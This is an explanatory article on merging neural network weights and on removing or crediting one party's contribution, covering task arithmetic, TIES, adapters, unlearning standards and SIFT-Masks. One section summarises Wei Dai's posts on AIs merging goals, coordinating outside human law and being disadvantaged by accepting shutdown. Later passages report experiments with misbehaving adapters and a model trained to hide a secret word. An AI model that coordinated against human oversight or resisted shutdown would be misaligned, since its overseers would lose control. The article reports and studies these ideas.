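# Separating one party's contribution from merged neural network weights

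## How several models become one set of weights

Model merging combines the parameters of several trained neural networks into a single network, usually without further training. The merged network takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. Developers mostly use merging to combine skills, such as one model's ability in mathematics and another's in programming. The models may also come from different people or organisations, one of which may later want to withdraw its contribution. Whether that is possible depends first on the arithmetic used to merge the models.

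### Weights, base models and task vectors

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers used in these operations, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Training from scratch is expensive, so most developers take a trained general model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own. In a merger between principals (the people or organisations for whom the models act), each principal typically brings its own fine-tuned version of the same base model.

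What a principal has added to the base model is then easy to write down. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term task vector for the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. It has one number for each weight, which gives the size and direction of the change that fine-tuning made. Adding the task vector to the base model's weights gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. The name comes from experiments in which each model had learned one task, such as recognising traffic signs, but the same subtraction works equally well for a model that a company has fine-tuned on its own records.

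A model with only two weights can illustrate the arithmetic. Both weights are zero in the base model. Party A's fine-tuning moves them to (3, −1), and party B's moves them to (1, 2). Because the base weights are zero, these pairs are also the two parties' task vectors. Their sum is (4, 1).

### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

Plain averaging takes the mean of the n models, weight by weight:

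θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

In the example, this gives (2, 0.5). Developers can also give some models more influence than others, using coefficients that add up to one. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small language models for finance and Thai, explains why this average amounts to adding task vectors. Every model contains the base weights, and since the coefficients add up to one, the average contains exactly one copy of the base. The rest of the average is the sum of the parties' task vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient.

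Task arithmetic starts from the task vectors directly. It adds them up, scales the sum by a factor λ and adds the result to the base:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1 the example gives (4, 1), and with λ = ½ it gives the average again. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on data held back from training. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version with a separate coefficient for each task vector, and a coefficient may be negative.

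In an early experiment, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks and added the task vectors in every possible combination. Merged pairs kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and the best merger of all eight kept 91.2%. They also subtracted task vectors from the base model. For the largest CLIP model they tried, this cut average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. This only partly resembles taking a party out of a merger, because the vector had never been added to the base model, so subtracting it pushed the model below its starting point.

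The third rule, TIES, is not a plain sum. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed it after observing that a large entry in one task vector often gets diluted by small, unimportant entries in the others, or cancelled by an entry of the opposite sign. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep only the largest entries by absolute size (the top 20% in their standard recipe) and set the rest to zero.
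2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the surviving entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: for each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

The last step is to scale the resulting vector by λ and add it to the base, as in task arithmetic. In the example, with λ = 1 and no trimming, the first weight's entries, 3 and 1, are both positive, and their mean is 2. The second weight's entries, −1 and 2, have a positive total, so only B's 2 is kept. The merged model is (2, 2). If each party first trims its vector to the larger of its two entries, A is left with (3, 0) and B with (0, 2), and the merged model is (3, 2). In both cases A's −1 is dropped, and subtracting A's original task vector no longer leaves B's.

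Across eleven fine-tuned models, Yadav and colleagues found that trimming all but the top 20% of entries left performance about the same. On a set of image tasks where the separate models averaged 94.2%, plain averaging reached 79.6%, task arithmetic 84.5% and TIES 86.0%.

### Interference

A merged model differs from its parts largely because of interference, the change that one party's task vector causes in how the merged model processes another party's inputs. Interference arises even when the weights add up perfectly, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. Suppose the two-weight network multiplies its input x by the first weight and then by the second. A's model outputs −3x and B's outputs 2x. The summed weights (4, 1) give 4x, so users of B's model get twice the output they did before. The averaged weights (2, 0.5) give x, although the average of the two outputs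 is −½x, which has the opposite sign.

Touayouch and colleagues call the ideal opposite case weight disentanglement, in which the merged model behaves exactly like A's own model on A's inputs, like B's on B's inputs, and like the base model on all others. Real models come closer to this than the toy network does. One reason may be that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, as Ilharco and colleagues found. The largest overlaps they found were between similar tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. But nearly orthogonal vectors can still interfere badly, as the two in the example do with a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, where 0 would mean a right angle.

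Interference also grows with the number of models merged. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting*, merged 20, 50 and 100 specialised versions of a CLIP model. The table gives average accuracy in percent. ReForge, the strongest of the eleven existing methods they compared, fits the merged weights to the specialists' internal activations instead of only summing task vectors.

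| Models merged | Base model | Separate specialists | Task arithmetic | TIES | ReForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.6 | 93.7 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 90.0 |
| 50 | 53.2 | 92.2 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 83.7 |
| 100 | 48.1 | 89.8 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.4 |

When 100 models are merged, task arithmetic and TIES score only a few points above the untouched base model. The losses are also very uneven. Under task arithmetic, the worst-performing fifth of tasks kept on average about 14% of their specialist models' accuracy. A principal whose share has nearly disappeared in this way might well have reason to leave. However, like most of the evidence in this field, these results come from merging models for tasks that one research group prepared, not models serving different people.

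### Why the models need a common base

If two groups each train a network from scratch, merging the two networks usually produces one that has lost the abilities of both. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey from Tencent, gives two explanations.

One explanation concerns the shape of the loss. If each possible setting of the weights is a point in a landscape, with the loss as its height, a trained model sits in a valley. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so models with a common base tend to stay in the same valley, and the points between them also have low loss. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. At every mixture (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1, the loss is at most slightly above that of the worse model. Song and Zheng also give a bound for the midpoint. Its loss exceeds the average loss of the two models by at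 most c/8 times the squared distance between them, where c limits how sharply the landscape can curve, so averaging can raise the loss less when the models are closer together. Theory has not yet explained why the valley is wide enough to hold such different fine-tunings of a very large model.

The other explanation is that the units inside a layer of a network have no natural order. Shuffling them, and shuffling the connecting weights to match, produces a network that computes exactly the same thing. A layer of ten units allows 3,628,800 such arrangements. Two networks trained from scratch will have settled on different ones, so the unit that responds to wheels in one may occupy the place of the unit that responds to windows in the other, and averaging blends the two into something useless. Fine-tuning from a common base keeps every unit in its place. Methods exist for matching up the units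 of unrelated networks before averaging, but people who merge language models seldom use them. *Model Merging* (2026), a work on the foundations of the technique, states that merging arbitrary models is not feasible, and its experiments use 27 models that all descend from the base model Mistral-7B. *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merged language models, notes that even some models with the same ancestor do not fit together, because their developers changed the architecture or the way the model splits text into tokens.

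### Low-rank adapters

Many principals train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, instead of the full set of weights. This leaves the base model frozen and learns a correction to the weight matrix of each selected layer. The correction is sPQ, where s is a fixed scale and P and Q are thin matrices (the literature calls them B and A, but here those letters name the parties). For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, a full task vector has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter stores about 131,000.

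Multiplying an adapter's factors together gives a task vector, which follows the same rules as any other. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a report on a model for visual perception, shows that a weighted sum of several adapters fits exactly into one larger adapter, made by placing the factors of the smaller ones side by side. In a check on three layers, the result differed from the true weighted sum by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Adding the factors separately gives the wrong result, because (P₁ + P₂)(Q₁ + Q₂) contains each party's own product plus the cross terms P₁Q₂ and P₂Q₁, which belong to neither party.

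Adapters also make up much of the public supply of fine-tuned models. According to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them. Filtering those for one popular base model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, left 958 usable adapters, all made by outside users.

### How widely developers merge weights

Song and Zheng call merging a mainstream component of language model development, and developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 support this, at least within single organisations. Cohere built its model for business use by taking a weighted average of separately trained experts. *Command A* (2025) reports that more complex methods brought no significant gain. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved the merged model in that expert's domain, as expected, but the damage to other domains was much harder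 to predict. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the same approach for a model of several hundred billion parameters. Different teams trained the experts on different computing clusters, and merging them took a few minutes. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which documents a company's self-hosted model, the developers merged three experts by spherical interpolation, a variant of averaging that follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line. They had first tried training on several domains at once, but the model got worse at following strict instructions.

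A milder form of merging combines successive snapshots of one training run. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of its last six checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports no uniform improvement from checkpoint merging, and the released model is an unmerged checkpoint. AI agents now merge models too. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro was assigned to improve another system and combined two trained models. The merged model solved 12 of 50 validation tasks with coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75 but only 5 with 0.30 and 0.70, though with 50 tasks some of that drop may be chance.

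Distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of several specialised teachers, is a serious alternative to weight merging. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) finds that merging takes almost no compute once the experts exist, while distillation takes the most compute of the options but better preserves each domain's gains. The difference can be large when specialists have drifted far apart. With six such specialists, the distillation method of *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) recovered 97.0% of their average gain, against 42.3% for the best weight-merging method, though its student started from merged weights. *InfiX-V1* (2026) also merges first, then distils from more than ten teachers. In such pipelines, distillation changes the merged weights, so the final model is no longer a sum of known parts.

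Merges of models from independent parties look less impressive. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tuned models, adapters or compressed copies. Their count depends on what uploaders chose to record and excludes what companies do internally. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing merges between independent parties. It tested six merging methods on twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, whose training aims could overlap or conflict. Most of the more elaborate methods did not notably improve even on the base model. For now, then, the typical merged model has one owner, who holds all the component models and can merge them again without one of them.

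### Merging weights, merging goals and exchanging messages

When people speak of two AI agents "merging", they often mean something other than combining weights. Two agents with different principals can combine in at least three ways. The principals can add or average the agents' weights, as described above. The agents can agree on a joint goal and hand over to a successor that pursues it. Or the agents can stay separate and cooperate by exchanging messages.

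The second idea goes back at least to the computer engineer Wei Dai. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners must then monitor managers and staff whose interests differ from their own. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this monitoring by building a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions (which assign each outcome a number according to how desirable it is) and transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would only have to verify, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed goal. Dai's proposal does not provide for either side to leave afterwards.

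Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which gives merging by combined utility functions as one example of how AIs might coordinate more easily than humans. Dai infers that AIs that can merge may not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans should not count on those laws for protection. Dai also argues that an AI that lets a human shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage. In a follow-up that June, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that many copies of a single AI, all loyal to the same person, could also coordinate easily, without explicit utility functions.

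Neither post makes any claim about adding or averaging neural network weights, or implies that doing so would combine two agents' goals. The two-weight network shows why one should not assume it would, since averaging the weights and averaging the outputs gave results with opposite signs. A joint successor also need not come from a weight merger. Its builders could train it from scratch towards the agreed goal, and it would then contain no task vector from either party. Conversely, anyone can average two published models without any agreement between their makers.

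Exchanging messages corresponds to what Dai called trading. Each agent keeps its own weights and principal, and the agents send each other text, files or the results of work. The parties still have to bargain and enforce their agreements, but either principal can stop its agent from sending anything more without altering the other agent's weights. The other agent may still have what it already received.

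## What counts as one party's contribution, and as taking it out

A party that wants to leave a weight merger may want the others to continue with a model unaffected by its contribution, or it may want its own model back. It may also expect the ability it brought to disappear from the others' model. These goals require different operations, and an operation that achieves one can fail at another.

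### Removal, recovery and decomposition

Removal means producing the merged model without one party's contribution. Recovery means extracting one party's model from the merged model, and full decomposition means splitting the merged model into every party's contribution. For a plain sum of two task vectors on a known base, all three are the same operation. Subtracting A's vector (3, −1) from the sum (4, 1) leaves B's vector (1, 2), which removes A, recovers B and decomposes the merged model.

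With a third party, removing A's contribution no longer isolates B's. If C adds (0, 1), the sum is (4, 2), and subtracting A's vector leaves (1, 3). That pair alone is not enough to determine how much came from B and how much from C.

Under TIES, solving either removal or recovery does not solve the other, even with two parties. TIES drops A's second entry and merges the two vectors into (2, 2), so subtracting A's vector does not leave B's. If A has kept a copy of its own model, nobody needs to recover it, but that copy alone does not make removal possible. If the operator, who runs the merged model, has instead kept the version from before A joined, going back to that version removes A perfectly. Comparing the two versions still does not reveal A's model, because any value between −2 and 0 for A's second entry would have led to the same merged weight.

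### The retrained reference

The usual standard for judging a removal is the retrained reference, the model that the same procedure would have produced if the departing party had never taken part. The idea comes from machine unlearning, which studies how to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model. There, the reference is a model trained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this retraining the "gold standard". For today's largest models, however, it is often too expensive.

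When a merger averages the parties' vectors, "the same procedure" without A means averaging only the vectors that remain. Subtracting half of A's vector from the average (2, 0.5) leaves (0.5, 1), which is half of B's vector. Averaging over B alone would give B's full vector, (1, 2), so the operator must also rescale what is left after the subtraction.

Merging procedures that select which models to include are harder to handle. *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) selects the best available model for each of several categories of task, then searches for the best coefficients. If one of the selected models had never existed, the procedure might have picked a runner-up that is not in the merger. The retrained reference would then contain the runner-up's contribution, which subtraction from the merged model could not add. Even an operator who knows every part of the merged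 model would have to run the selection again.

Training is also partly random, so the same data in a different order, or with different starting values, give slightly different weights. The reference is therefore, strictly, a probability distribution over possible models, but it is a single model if the remaining parties' fine-tuned models are fixed and the merging rule is not random.

### The same weights, the same behaviour or no trace

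Under the strictest standard, removal has to give the same weights as the reference. Because of the randomness, the formal version compares probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the established definition. Let R be any set of possible weight settings. A removal method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if

Pr[reference in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result in R] + δ

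and if the same holds with "reference" and "result" exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of outcomes can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. When both numbers are zero, nobody can tell from the weights which procedure produced them. The literature calls a removal that yields the retrained reference itself exact unlearning. Bogen and colleagues avoid that name, because it can suggest that a method perfectly removes anything one might want gone.

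A weaker standard is the same behaviour. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) mentions a common variant of the definition that leads towards it: a "publish" function first turns the weights into some other quantity, and the comparison applies only to what comes out. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define the behavioural standard directly, as a bound on the distance between predictions. For a model θᵤ after removal, a reference θᵣ and m test inputs x₁, …, xₘ, the distance is

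d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

where Pred is the model's prediction, written as a list of numbers. Retrain equivalence holds if d is at most a chosen tolerance ε (unrelated to the ε above). The title refers to a proof that some cheap removal methods cannot always reach this standard after training in several stages.

In the two-weight network, suppose the reference is B's model, which computes 2x, and the model left after removal computes 2.1x. On the test inputs 1, 2 and 3, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, so their mean, d, is about 0.047. This is within a tolerance of 0.05. So is the result for a model that matches the reference on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and is off by 5 on the last, since d is then only 0.025. If that last input makes the model output the departed party's confidential data, a low d is poor evidence that the party's contribution has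 been removed.

The choice of test inputs matters just as much. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) mixed a harmless adapter with one trained to give bad medical advice. The medical adapter also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When the harmless adapter had 40% of the weight, harmful answers to unrelated questions had dropped to 10% of their original rate, but bad medical advice was still at 37%. Someone who tested only unrelated questions would have thought the medical adapter's influence was nearly gone.

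The remaining standard is that no extractable trace is left, meaning that nobody who examines the model can find anything that is there because of the departed party. Exact unlearning meets this standard automatically, at least for the weights. Matching behaviour on a test set does not, because a difference may show only on other inputs or after further training. Leaving no trace is not enough either, because an operator who resets the merged model to the base model leaves no trace of A but also destroys B's contribution. The retrained reference is also needed to decide what counts as a trace. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may produce from what it has learned about other numbers even if it never saw that one.

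### Two meanings of "unmerging"

Two models with different weights can behave identically but give different results when merged with a third. In the two-weight network, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both compute 2x. Averaging (1, 2) with A's (3, −1) gives (2, 0.5), which computes x, while averaging (2, 1) with it gives (2.5, 0), which always computes 0.

In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this to protect published models against merging. Their method, MergeLock, inserts a random matrix and its inverse at matching places in a model's attention layers, which in a language model relate the words of a text to one another. The two matrices cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but its weights no longer lie in the same valley of the loss landscape as those of related models. In most of their experiments, merging a protected model with others cut the merged model's performance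 by more than 95%.

In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim during fine-tuning by training an update to work at full strength and fail at any other. Averaging N models scales each update by 1/N, so the protected update fails. Used alone, it has an average accuracy of 88.1% on eight image tasks, the same as without protection.

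"Unmerging" in this sense means making a model resistant to being merged. It does not remove a party's contribution from a model that has already been merged.

### Abilities that only the combination has

Even a clear standard for removal does not settle what each party contributed. *Model Merging* gives the example of merging a model that can program with one that speaks Japanese. The merged model may be able to program in Japanese, an ability that neither party contributed.

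Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) measured a case of this kind in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They merged a Japanese language model with two English maths models, all descended from the same base, and tested them on 250 maths problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The Japanese model scored 9.6%, the maths models 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model 52.0%. Much of the gain depended on the merge settings, which they found by trying 1,000 on a separate set of problems. TIES with standard settings scored only 4.4% with the same three models. Whoever searched for the settings therefore also has some claim to the ability, despite contributing no task vector.

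A surplus of this kind can also arise without joining two skills. Maiti and colleagues merged three models that specialise in calling software tools, and the merged model solved 32 of the 380 tasks that all three had failed. In one of these tasks, the three models had filled in a month that the request did not specify, and the merged model correctly left it out. Averaging may have cancelled a mistake in such cases.

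In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) merged models that independent groups had published, which is closer to a merger between principals. A merger of a finance model and a maths model beat the better of the two by more than 2 points on average over 18 financial tasks. Adding a Japanese model lowered the overall score with every merging method they tried. On that benchmark, the Japanese model's contribution was negative, and taking it out would have raised the score.

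If neither party has the ability alone, the reference retrained without A lacks it, and so does the reference retrained without B. Removing either party's contribution should therefore remove the ability, even though the remaining party could fairly regard it as partly its own. Task arithmetic still divides the weights cleanly into A's vector and B's vector, but it does not divide the ability between them.

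In joint training, each party's updates build on weights the others have already changed, so even the weights may not divide into separate contributions. Zhou and Rodolà compared adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. Two adapters had each learned one kind of question, and a third had learned both together. The adapters were tested on finding a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. The jointly trained adapter found it in 23.7% of cases, the separately trained ones in at most 9.5%, and mergers of those two in 6.2% to 12.6%.

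The best weighted sum of the two separately trained adapters accounted for only 37% of the jointly trained adapter's squared size in one model family and 30% in another. The remainder scored 0% on its own, but adding it to the weighted sum raised the score from 9.7% to the jointly trained adapter's 23.7%. No weighted sum of the two separate adapters can produce this remainder, so it cannot be assigned to either of them. The experiment combined two training tasks rather than two parties' contributions, but it shows that adding up what each party would have learned alone can miss most of what they learn together.

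### Shared skills and the order of joining

Two parties may also contribute the same skill. Zhou and Rodolà merged an adapter for bad medical advice with one for risky financial advice, both of which had produced the same general misbehaviour. At equal weights, the merged model kept 95% of that misbehaviour in one model family and 92% in another. When they merged the medical adapter with a harmless one instead, 1% and 0% remained. Removing the medical adapter from the merger of the two harmful ones should leave the general misbehaviour in place, because the reference, which still contains the financial adapter, has it as well. A principal therefore cannot take the survival of its skill as proof that removal has failed.

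The order in which parties join can change the merged weights. If an operator averages A with B and later averages the result with C, C counts for half of the final average and A and B for a quarter each. If C had been in the first pair, it would have counted for only a quarter. When the order matters in this way, the reference for a merger without A must specify the order in which the others would have joined.

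The order in which parties are merged can also change how much each appears to add, even when it doesn't change the final weights, as under task arithmetic. A party merged after the model already has a skill appears to add nothing, though the same party would have appeared to supply the whole skill if it had been merged first.

### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages the gain each party adds over all possible orders of adding the parties. If a base model scores 40 points on a test, A's model 60, B's model 50 and the merged model 80, the gain to divide is 40 points.

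| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 |

A receives 25 points of credit and B receives 15. For n parties there are n! orders, which one can group by the set S of parties already present when party i joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the value that the parties in S achieve together. *Compositional RL* (2026) states that this rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable parties receive equal credit, a party that never changes the result receives none, and a party's credit in a combination of two games is the sum of its credits in each.

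Dividing credit, however, is different from dividing weights. In the example, removing A lowers the score by 30 points, although A was credited with 25, and leaves B with a gain of 10 instead of 15. The gap between a party's credit and the effect of removing it is widest when two parties bring an identical skill. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows that each then receives half the credit, although removing either one changes nothing.

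A share of credit also does not indicate which weights to change. A's credit is 62.5% of the gain, but subtracting 62.5% of the summed task vector (4, 1) would leave (1.5, 0.375), which does not resemble B's task vector, (1, 2). A different test could also reverse the credits without any change to the weights.

Computing the credits requires removing parties from the merger, because every v(S) is the score of a model that contains only the parties in S, and somebody has to build that model first. Maiti and colleagues could do this for four models because they held all of them and could average any subset. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a method for crediting artists whose work helped to train an image generator, addresses a case that takes more computation, since each subset requires training a new model. An operator who cannot produce the merger without A therefore cannot calculate A's Shapley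 value exactly.

### Removing examples and removing a concept

A principal may expect more from removal than the retrained reference provides. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two goals. They propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training examples, and keeping "unlearning" for removing everything the model has learned of the concept or behaviour that those examples represent. In these terms, the (ε, δ) definition above and exact unlearning both concern untraining.

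Untraining and unlearning differ in what their reference models leave out of the training data. If D is all the training data and S the examples to forget, the reference for untraining is a model trained on D without S. The reference for unlearning is a model trained on D without any example of the concept, including examples outside S. Suppose two hospitals have each contributed what their models learned about the same disease. Untraining the first hospital's records leaves a model that still recognises the disease from the second hospital's cases. Unlearning the disease would also remove part of the second hospital's contribution, which the first hospital's departure alone hardly justifies.

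How much untraining changes a model depends on how unusual the examples are. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a measure of memorisation for a single example: the probability that the model predicts its label after training on it, minus the probability that it does so otherwise. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high because no model would predict that label without training on the picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores low, and untraining it may require no change to the model. Similarly, removing a principal's contribution should have a visible effect if its data are unusual, but even a perfect removal may make no difference if its data resemble everyone else's.

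Some contributions have no clear reference for unlearning, because the definition needs a set of examples that make up the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, because these capabilities may arise from many kinds of data. A party that claims to have made the merged model "better at reasoning" would face the same difficulty.

Bogen and colleagues also distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress it, through further training or filters around the model, and the information may remain in the weights. Removing information does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar outputs. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model that can draw Mickey Mouse on request even though the only pictures of the character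 in its training data were personal photographs. They doubt that unlearning methods will ever deliver full legal compliance, but think the methods can support more limited aims.

They also point out that before retraining a model without a concept, someone must decide what the concept includes, such as whether photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes count as Spider-Man. Boundaries are easier to draw in a weight merger than in training data, because a party's contribution usually arrives as a single file with a known owner. This advantage shrinks if the other parties have trained on the departing party's data or its model's outputs, because their task vectors then carry some of the departing party's influence.

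## Removing a contribution when its record has been kept

When the merging rule is a plain sum and the operator still has A's task vector, one subtraction removes A, as when (4, 1) − (3, −1) left B's (1, 2). With more parties, subtracting the vector of party u from the merged model θ gives

θ − λτᵤ = θ₀ + λ(sum of all the other task vectors)

The right-hand side is the model that task arithmetic would have produced without u, so the subtraction is exact unlearning if the operator would have chosen the same λ. It also removes the interference that u caused, which arises only while u's vector is part of the weights. The operator doesn't need the other parties' models or data. But the method assumes that somebody has u's vector, as *Unmerge* (2026) notes of earlier work on subtraction.

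The operator also needs to know the coefficient used in the merge. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) merged four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and searched for the best coefficients, including negative ones. The best value for the maths adapter on the paper's probe questions was −0.5, so an operator would have to add half of that adapter's vector to remove it from the merged model. The paper also found that some public adapters belong to a different version of the base model, with nothing to indicate it. An operator who later recomputes A's task vector from the wrong base version will leave part of the difference between the two versions in the merged model. The safest record is an exact copy of what the operator added.

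Low-rank adapters can make removal even simpler. In the combined adapter that *Open Vision Banana* describes, each original adapter occupies its own block of 64 columns in one factor and 64 rows in the other. Deleting A's blocks and rescaling the remaining coefficients removes A. However, the developers released their merged model as a single set of 16-bit weights, which no longer has separate blocks.

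### Why subtraction fails under TIES

TIES without trimming merged the same two vectors into (2, 2). Subtracting A's vector from that gives (−1, 3), but TIES returns (1, 2) for B alone.

The two weights are wrong for different reasons. The first merged weight is the mean of 3 and 1, so A contributed only 1.5 to it, and including A halved B's contribution. The second merged weight contains nothing from A, because TIES dropped A's −1, so subtracting −1 adds 1 to the weight when there is nothing to remove.

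An operator who had also recorded which entries TIES kept could repair this pair by doubling the first weight before subtracting 3 and leaving the second alone. This would not work if A's second entry had been −3. The total would then be negative, so TIES would drop B's 2 and the merged weight would be −3. Without A the weight should be 2, but any entry of B's between 0 and 3 would have led to the same −3. The operator cannot recover the 2 from any record of A's part in the merger and needs B's vector.

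Subtraction works when each party's addition to the merged weights depends only on that party. Trimming meets this condition, because TIES ranks each vector's entries separately, but electing a sign does not. Rules that weight the models by importance also seem to fail. Yadav and colleagues give the formula for one of them, Fisher merging, which multiplies each party's weight by an estimate F of how strongly that party's predictions depend on it:

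θ = (F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂ + … + Fₙθₙ) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

When A leaves, the denominator changes, and so does everyone else's share. But the numerator and the denominator are both plain sums, so A's terms can be subtracted from each. If A's weight is 3 with importance 3, and B's weight is 1 with importance 1, the merged weight is 10/4 = 2.5. An operator who has kept the 10 and the 4 separately can subtract A's 9 and 3 to get (10 − 9)/(4 − 3) = 1, which is B's weight. RegMean, a method that fits each layer of the merged model to the parties' internal activations, has the same structure with matrices in place of the importances, though each party's matrices take up as much space as the model itself. A contribution that depends on the other parties can therefore still be removed, unless the merging rule discards information needed to merge the remaining parties' weights.

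### SIFT-Masks

Plain sums are easy to undo but perform badly when they combine many models. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that performs better and still allows subtraction. One way to improve a large merger is to give each party a mask, a list of the merged weights to switch on when serving that party. Existing methods of this kind, such as TALL-masks, compute a party's mask by comparing its task vector with the merged one, so removing one party can change everyone's mask.

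Their method, SIFT-Masks, avoids the comparison by fixing the signs before training starts:

1. The operator draws a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight. All parties use the same signs.
2. Each party fine-tunes the base model on its own data. After each training step, it resets to zero every entry of its task vector that has the wrong sign.
3. The party's mask marks the entries that are not zero at the end.
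4. The operator adds up the task vectors and keeps only the sum and the masks.
5. To serve a party, the operator applies that party's mask to the sum and divides by the number of parties.
6. To remove a party, the operator subtracts its task vector from the sum and deletes its mask.

In the two-weight example, suppose both random signs are plus. If we ignore how training would adapt to the restriction, A's vector becomes (3, 0) and B's stays (1, 2). The sum is (4, 2), and subtracting (3, 0) leaves B's vector. TIES also uses one sign per weight, but it computes that sign from all the vectors, whereas the signs in SIFT-Masks don't depend on who took part.

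Kuo and colleagues compare how much retraining different methods need to remove one task, where a task is one party's data. The table applies when the operator has discarded the individual models. T is the number of tasks that remain, and S is the number of groups, or shards, into which SISA divides the data. The storage column counts full-sized models.

| Method | How it works | Tasks to retrain | Storage |
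|---|---|---|---|
| Central fine-tuning | Trains one model on all the data | T | 1 |
| SISA | Trains a model per random shard and combines their outputs | T/S | S |
| Plain merging | Adds or averages task vectors | 1 | 1 |
| TIES | Elects signs from all task vectors | T | 1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | Thins out each task vector separately, then merges | 1 | 1 |
| TALL-masks, EMR-merging | Compute masks from individual and merged models | T | 1 + T/32 |
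| SIFT-Masks | Computes masks from individual models only | 1 | 1 + T/32 |

A mask takes a thirty-second of the storage of a model because it needs one bit per weight instead of 32. The figure of T for TIES overstates the burden on an operator who had kept all the task vectors, because that operator could run TIES again without A's task vector and without any training.

The experiments used models of 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters. On three of the four main datasets, each task was one person's posts on Twitter, Reddit or Stack Overflow. This is fairly close to having separate parties, although one research group trained all the models. SIFT-Masks improved accuracy over plain merging by roughly 5 to 80 percentage points. The largest gain was on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. With 200 models merged, plain merging did no better on TOFU than the untouched base model, while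 SIFT-Masks gave the correct answers a probability above 90%.

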